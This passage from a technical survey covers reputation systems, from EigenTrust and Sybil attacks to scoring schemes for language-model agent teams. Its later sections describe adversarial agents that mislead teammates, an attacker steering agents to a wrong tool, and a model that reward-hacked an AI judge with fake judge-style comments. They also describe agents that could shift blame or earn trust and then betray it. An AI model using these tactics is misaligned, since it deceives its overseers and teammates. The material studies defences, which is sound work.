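The main simulations had 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and enough malicious peers to make up 0% to 70% of the network. Good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. The baseline was a network without scores, where each peer chose at random among those offering the file.

With EigenTrust, a peer chose which peer to download from with probability proportional to the scores, but 10% of the time it picked a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers could earn a reputation. Always choosing the peer with the highest score worked poorly in a trial with 20 honest peers. It sent more and more of the downloads to one peer, and that peer was different in each run.

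When 40% of peers formed a malicious ring, about 87% of downloads were bad under random choice and about 10% under EigenTrust. The EigenTrust figure was almost the same when the malicious peers acted separately. EigenTrust resisted the ring because it used pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues report that without pre-trusted peers, a ring greatly raises its members' scores.

In these runs, Kamvar and colleagues assumed that the scores were computed correctly. In the version for real networks, several other peers compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a ring of more than 40% of the network's peers could corrupt that vote.

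Malicious peers did better when they earned some honest ratings. In a network with 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the attack worked best when the malicious peers sent real files half the time, and 28% of downloads were then bad. Malicious peers could also divide the work, with some acting as spies that sent only real files and gave all their trust to partners that sent only fake ones. With 500 real uploads, this team caused about 5,000 bad downloads, while peers that each mixed real and fake files caused about 2,500 with the same number.

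The spies exploit the design's assumption that peers who are honest about files also rate others honestly. A spy's file record is perfect, so more evidence about its files would not lower its score. Separate scores for doing work and for judging it could defend against this, but the system would then need other evidence about who judges well.

### Many identities

EigenTrust removes one motive for whitewashing because newcomers start with a score of zero, so a peer with a bad record gains no score by returning under a new name. But 10% of downloads go to the pool of peers with a score of zero, which anyone can join. An attacker can fill this pool with new identities, send one fake file from each, and then replace that identity with another. If 1,000 fake newcomers and ten honest ones offer a file, the honest ones together supply only about one download in a thousand, so they have almost no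 chance to build a reputation.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest making it harder to join the network, for example by requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot. Such a puzzle is little use in a network whose honest members are programs, because it would keep them out too.

Extra identities also help a peer that already has some trust. If X in the four-peer example had no partner and gave all its trust to A, its score would be 0.09. By inventing Y and exchanging ratings with it, X doubles its own score to 0.18 and gains a second identity with a score of 0.15.

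Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric scoring rule can stop agents from using Sybils to rise in the ranking, unless it gives everyone the same score. Traupman describes symmetric rules as those whose scores do not change when the agents are relabeled. Under such a rule, scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, and no agent has a special position.

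This is because an attacker can copy the whole network. Suppose Y creates four new identities, A′, B′, X′ and Y′, and has them rate one another exactly as the originals do. The two halves of the network then have the same structure, so a symmetric rule must give A′ the same score as A, and B′ the same score as B. Y therefore controls a copy that ties with the top-ranked original peer. No honest peer has to rate the copies. According to lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

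Treating some agents differently from the start defeats the copying attack. If A is pre-trusted, no chain of ratings leads from A to the copied network, so every copy scores zero. But a list of trusted peers is not enough to make a score fully Sybil-proof, as X's gain from inventing Y shows.

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which asymmetric rules based on paths or flows of trust do resist Sybils. A maximum-flow rule treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the size of the rating. An agent's score is the most trust that could flow to it from a chosen observer. In the four-peer network, with A as the observer and the original counts as capacities, B scores 8 and X scores 2. Even if X creates a thousand identities and gives them enormous ratings, all their trust has to pass through the pipe from A to X, so none can score more than 2.

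The attacker can still improve its rank by lowering other peers' scores. Suppose A gives a rating of 2 to X and 1 to another peer, W, and X gives 2 to W. W then scores 3, because trust reaches it both directly from A and through X. If X withdraws its rating, W's score falls to 1, below X's unchanged score of 2.

Loiseau's slides give another rule that prevents this, PathRank. It rates each agent by the single strongest chain of trust from the observer to that agent, and a chain weakens with every step. An agent can therefore hurt only agents whose strongest chain passes through it, and they already rank below it.

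A flow rule's safety also depends on how the system uses the scores. The limit of 2 applies to each identity, so a thousand Sybils could have a score of 2 each. B wins with 8 if the system picks a single supplier, but the Sybils have a total of 2,000 if it adds up the scores as votes. EigenTrust would be better for voting, because a closed group's total score depends on how much trust outsiders give it, not on how many members it has.

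Flow and path rules also have drawbacks for honest agents. Different observers can get different rankings, and an honest agent scores nothing until a chain of ratings connects it to the observer. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off in such systems between working for many purposes, needing no trusted party and resisting Sybils. It proposes a system that tolerates Sybils.

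### What cheap names cost newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined how a community should treat newcomers when anyone can become one by taking a new name. In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before. In every round, some players leave and an equal number of new ones arrive.

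If names are permanent, a simple convention can keep everybody cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the convention in the previous round, and cheat anyone who broke it. This fails if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and cheat again, earning 2 a round instead of 1.

A harsher convention, in which everyone cheats forever after anyone's first offence, would in principle leave no player with a reason to cheat first. But one malicious player or one typing mistake would permanently end all cooperation.

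Under a more robust convention, veterans cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway, and every other pair cooperates. Suppose a tenth of the players are new in each round. A veteran who cheats another veteran and then changes its name gains 1 immediately. If it is still playing in the next round, it can expect to earn −0.8 as a newcomer instead of 1.1 as a veteran. With a 90% chance of still playing, its expected loss is about 1.7, which is more than it gained by cheating.

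The dues hurt the community as well as the newcomers. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the two earn a total of 1 instead of 2. In this example, 18% of the pairs consist of a veteran and a newcomer, so the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.91.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where a small but persistent share of moves are mistakes or acts of malice, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. A community can punish a cheat only as harshly as it treats newcomers, because the cheat can always rejoin as a newcomer. For the same reason, EigenTrust starts newcomers with a score of zero and the influence limiter gives them only a small starting allowance.

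They discuss two ways to avoid the dues. The first is an entry fee, which would let members trust newcomers but would shut out honest players who expect to earn little. The second is a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier". An issuer gives each person a single pseudonym for a given community, so nobody can drop a bad record there, and encryption hides who the person is. For software, the issuer would have to give the pseudonym to the agent's owner, because an owner can copy an agent at no cost and limiting each copy to one name would achieve nothing.

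### DRF: language models as graders

Language-model agents can read one another's work, so they can grade a solution even when nobody has run it or compared it with a known answer. *DRF* (dynamic reputation filtering; Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses these grades to decide which agents get the next task. A coordinator agent selects a team for each task. Every member writes a solution, and the other members grade it from 0 to 100.

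The system combines the grades into a weighted average *w*, in which a grader with reputation *r* has a weight proportional to e^*r*. It then compares *w* with a threshold that the designer has set for the task. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the updates are:

- at or above the threshold: new *r* = *r* + 0.1 × *w* × (1 − *r*)
- below the threshold: new *r* = *r* − 0.1 × *w* × *r*

Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. A solution graded 0.9 raises it to 0.545. As printed, the second formula penalizes worse failures less. A failing solution graded 0.5 lowers the reputation to 0.475, but one graded 0.1 lowers it only to 0.495, and one graded 0 leaves it unchanged. Lou and colleagues say worse work should bring a larger penalty, so the formula is probably a misprint. Replacing *w* with 1 − *w* would give the effect they describe.

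To choose a team, the coordinator uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard method for balancing agents that have done well against agents it has hardly tried. It adds a bonus to each agent's rating:

bonus = √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the total number of selections so far and *n* is the number of times the coordinator has selected this agent. After 90 selections, an agent chosen 10 times gets a bonus of 0.95 and one chosen 25 times gets 0.60. Reputation had a weight of 0.7 in the comparisons below, so that difference of 0.35 could offset half a point of reputation. The rest of the rating comes from cost. The printed formula adds cost instead of subtracting it, which would favour expensive agents. DRF had lower costs than its rivals in the experiments, so the program presumably subtracted cost.

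The experiments used groups of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-R1. Prompts told 30% of them to perform badly and 30% to perform well, with the rest in between. Each system picked three agents for programming tasks from HumanEval and five for logic-grid puzzles from BigBench. The comparison systems included DyLAN, which also selects agents through mutual ratings but doesn't carry reputations forward, and Reflexion, in which agents criticise and revise their work. The programming comparison also included CodeT, and the puzzle comparison included LLM-Debate, in which agents argue over the answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

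| System | Programming, 6 agents | Programming, 18 agents | Puzzles, 6 agents | Puzzles, 18 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT | 64.5 | 65.8 | – | – |
| LLM-Debate | – | – | 59.4 | 63.4 |
| Reflexion | 74.2 | 86.5 | 53.1 | 60.3 |
| DyLAN | 80.2 | 88.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| DRF | 84.3 | 92.9 | 64.6 | 70.5 |

DRF beat DyLAN, the closest rival, by 4.1 to 4.6 points on programming and by 2.1 to 4.3 on puzzles in these groups. With 12 agents, the leads were 3.4 and 1.5. Lou and colleagues averaged several runs but report no margins of error, so the smaller leads may be due to chance. They also didn't run DRF with equal weights for all graders, or with a team chosen by someone who knew which agents had the good prompts. Either run would have helped show how much the learned reputations contributed.

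The experiments also did not test dishonest graders. The agents with bad prompts wrote bad solutions, but every agent graded with the same honest prompt. EigenTrust's spies, by contrast, did good work and gave dishonest ratings.

The weights suggest that DRF would cope poorly with liars. Reputations lie between 0 and 1, so the most trusted grader can count at most e, or about 2.7, times as much as the least trusted. Suppose two honest agents have reputations of 0.9 and three liars have already fallen to 0.1. When one honest agent submits a solution, the other supplies 43% of the grading weight and the liars supply 57%, so the liars could still push a perfect solution below the threshold. At the start, when every reputation is 0.5, the liars would have 75% of the weight.

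Lou and colleagues also exempt an agent from further reputation checks once its reputation passes 0.9. An agent whose work always earns a grade of 0.9 becomes exempt in 18 rounds. After that, bad work would no longer affect its standing.

### RepuNet: gossip and cutting ties

DRF rates agents that share a goal on how good they are at the work. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents that can gain by exploiting one another. In its system, RepuNet, each agent keeps a private record on every agent it knows, with a description in words and a number from −1 to 1. After two agents deal with each other, RepuNet prompts each agent's model to revise its record using the old record and an account of the encounter, with no formula for the update. Each agent also writes a reputation for itself, based on how it thinks others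 see it.

Agents can then gossip about a partner that pleased or disappointed them, and the listener revises its own record. Finally, each agent decides whether to keep its link to the other, and so keep it as a possible partner in later rounds. Gossip can lead a listener to drop a link, even if the gossip is malicious, but the listener can form a new link only after interacting with the agent directly, however flattering the gossip.

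The experiments had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with instructions to favour the group and others with instructions to favour themselves. There were three scenarios:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.
- In the energy scenario, agents decide whether to join a voluntary programme that reduces consumption. Joining is inconvenient for the agent but benefits everyone.
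- In the investment scenario, one agent proposes how to share the returns. If the other agrees and invests, the money doubles, and the first agent can keep its promise or break it.

Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times and also tested the system with parts removed. The table gives the average cooperation rate, in percent, over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
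|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

In RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and left the defectors isolated. Without reputations or gossip, cooperation collapsed. Gossip added only two to four points when agents already kept records of their own dealings. This gain exceeded the variation reported for the full system only in the energy scenario, where the gain was 4 points and the variation was 3. Most of the benefit came from first-hand experience, so RepuNet is good evidence that remembering past partners helps language-model agents cooperate, but much weaker evidence for relying on what other agents report.

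Gossip may have added little partly because it contained few warnings. About 90% of it was positive, and the agents gossiped about most tended to have better reputations. When agents mostly pass on praise, a cheat has more time to find new victims. The negotiating agents that Sarker and colleagues studied had a similar bias towards positive evidence.

None of the three scenarios included agents instructed to spread false gossip. Ren and colleagues compared RepuNet only with reduced versions of itself. A fixed rule, such as cooperating with each partner until it defects, might have produced some of the same gains without a learned score.

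The 20 agents also kept their names throughout, so the experiments didn't test whitewashing. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defected and returned under a new name would earn 5 from every stranger willing to cooperate with it. RepuNet would have no record linking the two names. To prevent this, either its agents would have to be suspicious of all newcomers, with the loss that Friedman and Resnick calculated, or somebody would have to control who could get a new name.

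## Credibility scores in a team of language models

In DRF and RepuNet, agents rate one another, so a dishonest agent can influence the scores directly. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) instead uses a separate model, the judge, to rate the agents. The system is designed for teams in which adversaries, agents that deliberately push the team towards a wrong answer, may outnumber honest agents. It only changes how much each agent's answer counts and never expels an agent.

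### One round of scoring

For each question, the system goes through these steps:

1. Every agent drafts an answer.
2. Agents exchange answers with some of the others and may revise their own.
3. A coordinator combines the answers, taking the agents' credibility scores into account.
4. The judge gives the combined answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1.
5. The system divides the credit by giving each agent a contribution score. The contribution scores add up to 1.
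6. Each agent's credibility changes:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × *r*)

The learning rate η was 0.1 in the experiments. The coordinator is usually a language model that reads the answers and the scores, and no formula determines how much a score influences it. When the agents do not talk to each other, the system skips the second step and replaces the coordinator with a calculation. It turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists weighted by credibility, and returns the answer whose list is closest to the average.

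Contribution here means influence, whether good or bad. An agent that persuades everyone to accept a wrong answer has a high contribution, but it loses credibility because the reward is negative.

Suppose A and B are honest, X, Y and Z are adversaries, and all five start at 0.5. The team gets the first question right, the second wrong and the third partly right.

| Agent | Contributions in the three rounds | After round 1 (*r* = 1) | After round 2 (*r* = −1) | After round 3 (*r* = 0.5) |
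|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.515 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.3, 0, 0.4 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.525 |
| X | 0.1, 0.5, 0 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Y and Z, each | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.497 |

The adversaries gain credibility in the first round because a success raises the score of every agent that had any influence on it. In the second round, A loses a little credibility for taking part in a failure.

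The scores also move slowly. If the coordinator added them up as votes, A and B could outvote three agreeing adversaries only once the adversaries' scores fell below two thirds of A's and B's. That would take nine right answers for which the judge credited only A and B, or twelve wrong ones for which it blamed only the adversaries. Under weighted majority, one revealed answer is enough. In two of the runs that Ebrahimi and colleagues plot, both with five agents and their usual judge, all the scores stayed between about 0.25 and 0.60 over 100 questions.

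### The printed rule and the appendix

The paper's appendix follows the scores through two multiple-choice questions that the team got wrong, each with a reward of −1. The judge set each agent's contribution, which had to be between 0 and 1, so no score could rise under the printed rule. In the appendix, however, the score of an agent with a contribution of 0 rose from 0.4841 to 0.4940. The scores of agents with a contribution of 0.20 barely changed, and those of agents with 0.40 fell by about 2%.

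A slightly different rule reproduces all ten updates to within 0.0003:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × (contribution − 1/5) × *r*)

The program apparently compared each agent's contribution with an equal share, which is 1/5 in a team of five. This version is fairer to A, whose credibility would now rise by 1% after the second round because it played only a small part in the failure. It would also slightly lower the credibility of adversaries who had hardly any influence on a success. But it rewards an agent for looking uninvolved whenever the team fails.

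### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Ebrahimi and colleagues offer two ways to calculate contributions. One is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s for sharing a joint payoff fairly. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and record how much each newcomer changes the reward. An agent's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of joining. In symbols, with *N* agents and *R*(*S*) for the reward that a subset *S* of them would earn:

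value of agent *i* = sum over every *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] × [*R*(*S* with *i*) − *R*(*S*)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Suppose agent A gives the right answer and agents X and Y give the same wrong one. A team gives the most common answer among its members. It earns 1 if that answer is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if there is a tie or the team is empty.

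| Order of joining | Effect of A | Effect of X | Effect of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, X, Y | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| A, Y, X | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| X, A, Y | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Y, A, X | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| X, Y, A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Y, X, A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | +0.67 | −0.83 | −0.83 |

The three values add up to −1, the full team's reward. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes each agent in turn and measures how the reward changes. It would give A zero, because the team is wrong with or without A. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which three agents supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each has a Shapley value of 14/3, but leave-one-out gives all three zero, because any two would still earn the 14 points.

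Shapley values can be negative, which causes a problem for the printed update. In the example, the reward is −1 and X's value is −0.83, so their product is positive and X's credibility rises from 0.5 to 0.542. A's falls to 0.467. The rule thus raises the saboteurs' credibility and lowers that of the only agent that was right. Subtracting an equal share, as the program seems to have done, corrects neither error.

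Dividing each Shapley value by the team's reward fixes this and makes the contributions add up to 1, as the paper requires. A's contribution becomes −0.67 and X's becomes 0.83. Multiplying by the reward then restores the original signs, so A's score rises to 0.533 and X's falls to 0.458. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't print this step, and the appendix doesn't show whether they used it, because neither of its examples uses Shapley values. But they report that scores based on Shapley values behaved much like those based on the judge, so their program probably handled the signs correctly.

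The amount of computation is the larger obstacle. Three agents can form 7 different teams, five can form 31 and ten can form 1,023, and the calculation needs a reward for each team. This is feasible when the agents work separately, because the system can recombine answers it already has. When the agents talk to each other, each answer depends on who else was in the conversation, so the system would have to rerun the whole discussion without an agent to find out what the team would have done without it. Even with agents that worked separately, Jiang and colleagues needed an average of 96 model calls per question for three agents and 207 for four.

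Some tasks avoid this problem. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trains a small model to find contradictions in a collection of documents, and scores a group on the combined list its members report. A program can score any subset of the members from their lists alone. Two members who report the same contradiction share the credit, and each wrong claim counts only against the member who made it. If every member received the team's reward instead, a member who made only wrong claims would get as much as those who found the contradictions.

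### A judge that reads the transcript

When agents talk to each other, Ebrahimi and colleagues have the judge divide the credit among them. The judge receives the question, the conversation, each agent's answers and the final answer, and returns one number per agent. They instruct it to count each agent's indirect influence on the others as well as its direct contributions. Dividing the credit takes one model call, and the reward takes another.

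Jiang and colleagues measured how closely such a judge matches exact Shapley values, using three agents and 50 medical questions. They compared how the methods ranked the agents, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The judge scored 0.479 with a seventh of the computation needed for the exact values. Leave-one-out scored 0.575, although its total error was larger. The agents had worked separately, and each agent's contribution would probably be harder to isolate in a real debate.

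The paper's own method scored 0.814 at the same cost as the judge. It uses a language model to trace each graded point in the final answer back to the statements that point depended on. For example, if one agent finds the key evidence, another rephrases it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original evidence, the first and third share the credit.

The exact values also depended on a model's grades. Jiang and colleagues had a model grade the same answers three times. For 22% of the grading criteria, its three verdicts on at least one subset of agents did not all match. They removed these criteria before comparing the methods, so the results exclude the cases where credit was hardest to assign.

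Two papers test how well models assign blame after a failure, using Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-crafted cases but the right step in only 6.9%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a model, when asked directly, named the right agent in 53.5% of the hand-crafted cases and 42.1% of the automatically generated ones.

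A reputation system needs to identify only the agent responsible for a failure, and it can tolerate many errors if they are random. Suppose a judge blames the culprit half the time and otherwise picks evenly among four innocent agents. The culprit then gets four times as much blame as any other agent, so its score will fall below theirs. But if the judge tends to blame, say, whichever agent wrote the most, more rounds will only reinforce the wrong agent's bad reputation.

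A failure may also have no single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably trace the same failure to different steps. It finds that models attribute failures well when researchers sample their verdicts several times and accept more than one answer. If so, a judge that spreads blame over several agents may be more accurate than one that always blames a single agent.

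One appendix case illustrates the difficulty. The right answer was B, but the team answered C. One agent answered C throughout, and the judge gave it a contribution of 0.20, so its score did not fall. Another answered B for the first half of the discussion and then abandoned it. The judge gave that agent 0.40, and its score fell. Ebrahimi and colleagues present the case as a success because the judge spotted an adversary's influence and the two honest agents were not penalised.

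### What the scores gained

The main experiments used teams of two honest agents and three adversaries, which were prompted to give wrong answers and make them seem plausible. The agents and coordinator in each team all ran on the same small model, either Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) or Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The judge was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. The agents communicated either over six links drawn at random for each question or in a chain ordered by credibility, where each agent talked only to its neighbours.

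The table shows the percentage of questions that the team got right and the gain in percentage points over the same kind of coordinator without credibility scores. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and MMLU-MS contains multiple-choice questions on high-school mathematics and statistics. The research questions come from real web searches and have no single right answer.

| Team | GSM8K | MMLU-MS | MATH | Research questions |
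|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random links | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Llama, chain | 43.0 (+20) | 44.0 (+16) | 32.0 (+15) | 84.0 (+20) |
| Mistral, random links | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Mistral, chain | 13.0 (+11) | 32.0 (+6) | 8.0 (+6) | 77.0 (−7) |
| Qwen, random links | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (not given) | 59.0 (+17) |
| Qwen, chain | 60.0 (+10) | 52.0 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 90.0 (+5) |

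The scores helped in 22 of the 23 comparisons, with a median gain of 10 points. The gain of 51 points is doubtful because it implies that the Llama team got only 1% of the research questions right without scores, while the same model in a chain got 64%. Something other than a lack of scores probably went wrong in that run.

The cleanest test used Llama agents that did not communicate, because the two systems then differed only in their weights. Learned weights beat equal weights by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU-MS. Some of the larger gains in the table may therefore come from how the coordinator reacts to seeing scores, or from the order of the chain. In a separate experiment with four adversaries and one honest agent, only the scored team had its chain ordered by credibility, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the order.

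Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries from one to four on MMLU-MS. With credibility scores, accuracy stayed within two points of 31%, while the methods without scores never got above 24%. They rightly take this as evidence that the system is stable. But the questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right, and the system did only slightly better than that. Four honest agents with one adversary also did hardly better than one honest agent with four adversaries.

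Accuracy on MMLU-MS stopped improving at six communication links and fell beyond seven. Extra links also lengthen the transcript. If it exceeds the judge's limit, the system has to compress it, which can remove the evidence the judge needs to divide the credit.

### Where the scores failed

On GSM8K, plain majority voting did better than the credibility scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which has trouble assessing contributions to mathematical reasoning. Its errors get into the scores, and the coordinator sometimes favours an adversary as a result. Majority voting avoids this problem because it doesn't assess contributions.

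Majority voting sometimes did well even when most of the voters were adversaries. On MMLU-MS, where it came second to the credibility scores, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer. An adversary may do this to avoid detection after misleading the others, or because an honest agent persuaded it. On GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, voting probably also did well because the adversaries gave different wrong answers. The prompt told each adversary to make a mistake, but not to make the same mistake as the others. Two matching right answers then beat three different wrong ones. The colluders in the earlier five-agent example would have won the vote because they all gave the same wrong answer.

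The system also depends heavily on the quality of its judge. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge of the Qwen team on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 54%. That is a fall from 75.5% to about 21% if the figure is in percentage points, or to about 35% if it is a relative drop. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five, and the agents' credibility scores swung widely from one question to the next.

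GPT-4o mini failed as the judge on HumanEval, the set of programming tasks. On a sample of 50 tasks, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion. After discussion, a single agent solved 16%, and the scored team solved 16% in a chain and 12% with random links. Most of the drop therefore came from the discussion, and the scores did not reverse it. The judge had a reference solution and tests to read, but it often gave full reward to programs that didn't work. Running the tests would have given a more reliable reward without a judge.

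Ebrahimi and colleagues raise an objection to their own design. A more capable judge would make fewer mistakes, but it might also answer the question better than the team. They raise the same objection to an earlier system that used a stronger model to check the final answer.

The objection is weaker where grading is easier than solving, as it was in these experiments, because the judge could compare the team's answer with a reference answer. But a system that has a reference answer can also check each agent's own answer directly and apply weighted majority or a beta score, without dividing credit among the agents. The experiments did not compare contribution scores with this approach, so it is unclear whether the scores added anything. They would matter most for agents that do different parts of a job, since those agents have no complete answers to check.

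An operator could also use the judge only on an initial set of probe questions, then keep the learned scores fixed during real work. This would avoid the two judge calls per question, but the scores would not reflect any later change in an agent.

### Learned weights and majority voting

In simulations with six independent voters, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found majority voting nearly optimal when all the voters were strong and similar. Learned weights had a clear advantage when the voters' quality varied. Variation in quality is more likely to matter in larger groups. Rozza and colleagues formed 246 smaller groups from their nine models, and weights learned without labels beat equal weights in 79% of the groups of three, 98% of the groups of five and all the groups of seven.

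The best weights also differ considerably from credibility scores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a vote weighted by accuracy is the best possible rule when the system knows how accurate each agent is. Its weights are the log-odds weights that Dawid–Skene uses, which rely on errors being independent and are negative for an agent that does worse than guessing.

A credibility score can't reach zero or turn negative, because one round can cut it by at most 10%. When the system averages the answers, an adversary at 0.25 still pulls the result towards its own answer, half as strongly as an honest agent at 0.5. The score also keeps rising or falling as rounds accumulate, rather than settling at the agent's accuracy. With a contribution of 0.4 and a reward of 1 in every round, the printed rule would take an agent's score from 0.5 to above the stated maximum of 1 after 18 rounds.

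*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a system that uses negative weights in councils of three models. With one persistent adversary, the system estimated the adversary's reliability at about 0.18, compared with about 0.65 for the honest models, and the adversary's vote counted against the answer it gave. With two adversaries, the estimates for both were still below 0.25, but the honest model's estimate fell to 0.55 because the adversaries had influenced its answers. Negative weights are risky because a wrong estimate can turn a good agent's vote against the right answer, as happened in the failed fits that Rozza and colleagues describe.

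### Agents that play to the judge

The adversaries in these experiments tried to make the team fail but did not try to protect their own scores. They never saw the scores, and Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the contributions hidden to prevent strategic behaviour. The adversaries also became easier to persuade after several rounds. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that people, or models trained to deceive, could be much harder to catch. The experiments also did not cover adversaries that first earn a good score and then exploit it.

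An agent can also write to sway the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model to solve problems using another model's verdicts as the reward. The rewards kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell. The trained model wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments made to look like the judge's. It learned these tricks without being told to, because the judge rewarded them.

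Agents can also game a judge that divides credit among them. Under the rule that fits the appendix, an agent gains when the team fails and the judge attributes little of the failure to that agent. For instance, X could present its own wrong argument as B's idea and let B take the blame. A low contribution is also a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. When Jiang and colleagues inserted false information into agents' work, some that had contributed little could still ruin the final result because of their position in the workflow.

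Training the model to debate an opponent before the same judge kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, though the model took longer to reach its best accuracy. In a credibility system, B could act as the opponent by disputing X's account of who said what. B cannot do this at present, because hiding the contributions from the adversaries also hides them from the honest agents.

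## Trust built on good behaviour, and agents that later turn

In a build-up attack, an agent behaves well until others trust it and then exploits that trust. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version in which an attacker could earn a good score on probe questions before the real work began.

### How one stubborn agent sways a group

In one run, six agents, one of them an attacker, had to choose a software tool for sending a text message. The five honest agents all started with the right one, SMS_v2. The attacker argued that the obvious name was a trap and that the right tool was petFood. The honest agent at the centre of the network changed its answer after one round of discussion, and the other four followed in the next. After ten rounds they were still choosing petFood.

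Abedini and colleagues explain such cases with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people in a group influence one another. In each round, an agent's new belief is a mixture of its first belief, its current belief and a weighted average of its peers' beliefs. In a group where everyone talks to everyone, each honest agent eventually settles at

final belief = (1 − ψ) × first belief + ψ × weighted average of all final beliefs

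Here ψ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily others sway the agent. The attacker's belief never moves.

Suppose ψ is 0.8 and the honest agents start by giving the wrong answer a probability of zero. With six agents and equal weights for all five peers, the attacker has a weight of 0.2. Each honest agent ends up giving the wrong answer a probability of 44%. This is more than twice the attacker's weight, because each agent also hears from peers that the attacker has already swayed.

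Any one of three changes would bring the 44% down to 17%:

- cutting the attacker's weight from 0.2 to 0.05
- making the honest agents more stubborn, so that ψ falls to 0.5
- adding 15 honest agents, which dilutes the attacker's equal share to 0.05.

Adding agents requires more computation. Making agents more stubborn can be a very effective defence. Abedini and colleagues measure the attack success rate, the share of honest agents that the attacker moves from a right answer to a wrong one. With the attacker at the centre of the network, the rate on one benchmark was 0.99 for GPT-OSS-120B agents instructed to be highly agreeable and 0.15 for moderately agreeable ones. But stubborn agents find it harder to reach agreement, and one that is honestly mistaken can lead the others to its wrong answer. Reducing the attacker's weight avoids these problems, provided someone can identify the attacker.

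In the model, lowering the attacker's weight also has limits. If ψ is 1, the attacker eventually convinces everybody, however small its weight, because nothing ties the other agents to their initial beliefs. If every message has to pass through the attacker, the agents have no other peer to shift their weight to. Across all models and instructions, the average attack success rate was 0.65 for an attacker at the centre of the network, 0.33 when everyone talked to everyone, and 0.24 for an attacker at the edge.

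The agents argued in ordinary language and reported a probability for each answer. Abedini and colleagues fitted the model afterwards, so the agents calculated none of this themselves. The model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported beliefs, depending on the language model and benchmark. When the researchers fitted it only up to the seventh round, it still predicted the last three rounds well for most language models.

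### Three ways to set the weights

Abedini and colleagues decide whose weight to cut by having the system's owner score each agent against known answers. The owner attaches the score, from 0 to 1, to every message the agent sends. The other agents are instructed to rank their peers by score and follow the highest-ranked ones instead of the majority. No agent can see or change its own score.

They tested three schemes:

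- Under warm-up trust, the agents first answer ten probe questions. The owner squares each agent's share of right answers, so 80% correct gives a score of 0.64 and 50% gives 0.25. The scores then stay frozen.
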